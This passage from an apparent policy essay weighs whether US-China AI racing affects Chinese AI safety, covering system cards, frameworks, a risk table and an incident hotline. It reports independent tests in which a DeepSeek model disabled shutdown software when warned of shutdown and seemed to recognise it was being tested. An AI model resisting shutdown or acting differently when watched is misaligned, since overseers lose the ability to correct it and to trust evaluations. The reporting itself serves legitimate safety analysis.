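The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also weights a minor release the same as a flagship, and it doesn't include American companies, so it can't be used to measure how far behind the Chinese companies are.

Thorbecke (2026) argues in her Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* that the industry is now finding safety harder to ignore. Her best example is the 81-page system card Tencent published for its Hy4 model in November, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released its weights in stages. Alibaba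 added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Two companies also accepted weaker products. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, as Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. This approach suits open models, because a user who removes a model's refusals still can't easily add knowledge the model never learned. But it also makes the models less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need much of the same knowledge.

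These decisions apply to particular models, and a company could reverse any of them with its next release. A safety framework would commit the company in advance, although American frameworks aren't very strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that they "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

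The Chinese government released the country's main new framework of 2026, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, in September. It explicitly covers the risk of losing control of AI. It is a policy document, not a law, but officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. In July, Chinese authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

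October tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, suggest that the models themselves have become safer, though not safe enough. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from the company. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

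Other results from China are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but that there was no progress on loss of control. Tencent's and Moonshot's limits on hacking fit that pattern.

### Cause or coincidence

American racing is one of several possible causes of these changes. By the autumn of 2026, American companies had sped up, AI agents had broken into outside systems, foreign testers had published Kimi K3's weaknesses, and the two governments had started talks on AI. The Chinese companies acted soon after all these events, so the timing can't show which one mattered.

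Chinese concern about AI safety also began earlier. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety was already rising on Beijing's list of priorities in August 2024. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change largely to the technology's development, and partly to groups within China that brought the risks to leaders' attention. American speed may have contributed indirectly. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), Chinese analysts cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing. They would have seen that sign later if Anthropic had built the model more slowly.

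The Communist Party would also have reasons to keep AI under control even if the United States weren't racing. Writers at Lawfare predict that Chinese regulators will restrict very capable open models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the party.

Rivalry can even produce measures that look like safety precautions. According to CNAS (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Keeping those models private would make them harder to misuse, but a government that only wanted to stop rivals from using or copying them would do the same.

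A longer American lead could instead weaken Chinese regulation if China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives the best reason to fear this. It argues that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved between control and growth as leaders' views of the country's technological and economic position have changed. The race experiment also supports this concern, since players who were behind seemed somewhat more willing to take risks.

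The events of 2026 don't fit the simplest version of this fear. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, yet Chinese companies still added safeguards later that year. They might have added more if they had been closer to the frontier, or fewer if the Americans had pulled further ahead.

Dated records of how long each Chinese company tested its models before and after major American releases would help settle the question. Researchers can't tell whether Chinese companies are testing more or just publishing more, because there was no disclosure for 813 of 857 releases.

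### Four combinations of American and Chinese safety

The risk formula shows why it matters whether Chinese safety improves or worsens. The table starts from the same invented numbers as before, including a 60% chance that the Americans arrive first, then raises or lowers American safety by 5 points and Chinese safety by 10.

| What happens | American risk | Chinese risk | Safety differential | Total risk |
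| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 18% |
| Both become safer | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 11% |
| Only the Americans become safer, and China becomes less safe | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 19% |
| The Americans become less safe, and China becomes safer | 15% | 20% | 5 points | 17% |
| Both become less safe | 15% | 40% | 25 points | 25% |

The safety differential is largest when American safety improves and Chinese safety worsens, but total risk is then slightly higher than at the start. Total risk falls the most when both sides become safer, even though the differential shrinks. An American government that wanted a large differential for its own sake would therefore have a reason to welcome worse safety in China.

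When the Americans become less safe and China becomes safer, total risk can rise or fall, depending on the size of each change and on who is likely to win. Here it falls from 18% to 17%. If China improved for its own reasons, total risk would have fallen to 14% had the Americans stayed as careful as before. In that case, the decline in American safety added 3 percentage points, even though total risk fell.

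Current evidence suggests that Chinese AI safety is improving from a low base, at least against misuse, while the American record is mixed. If the Chinese improvement lasts and extends to loss of control, the safety case for racing will weaken even if American companies do not become less careful.

### The US–China incident hotline

The two governments could also speed up that improvement by sharing safety measures. In the example, China's improvement alone lowers total risk to 14%, the same as in the strongest case for racing.

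When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Neither government agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China.

An incident hotline is one of the easiest measures for rivals to share. If a swarm of AI agents started spreading through the internet, both countries would want to know quickly, and sending a warning would barely reduce the sender's lead. But a useful warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do. The hotline would help most with the incidents that a government had the strongest reasons to hide, because outsiders often discover the others on their own.

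Someone also has to know what to do with a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The only round of talks in 2024 gives reason for caution. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that it made no meaningful progress and that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

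The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced little beyond Trump's vague "joint guardrails". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, which Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed going further by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. Sharing research is harder than sharing warnings, because some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful. Tests for dangerous behaviour would be safer to share first, since they mostly help a developer find faults.

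There is no public sign that either government has used the hotline. The hotline's existence shows that the two countries can agree on a safety measure while they compete, but not yet that they will share information when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Better evidence of that willingness would be a government reporting a serious incident at one of its own companies before the other side found out.
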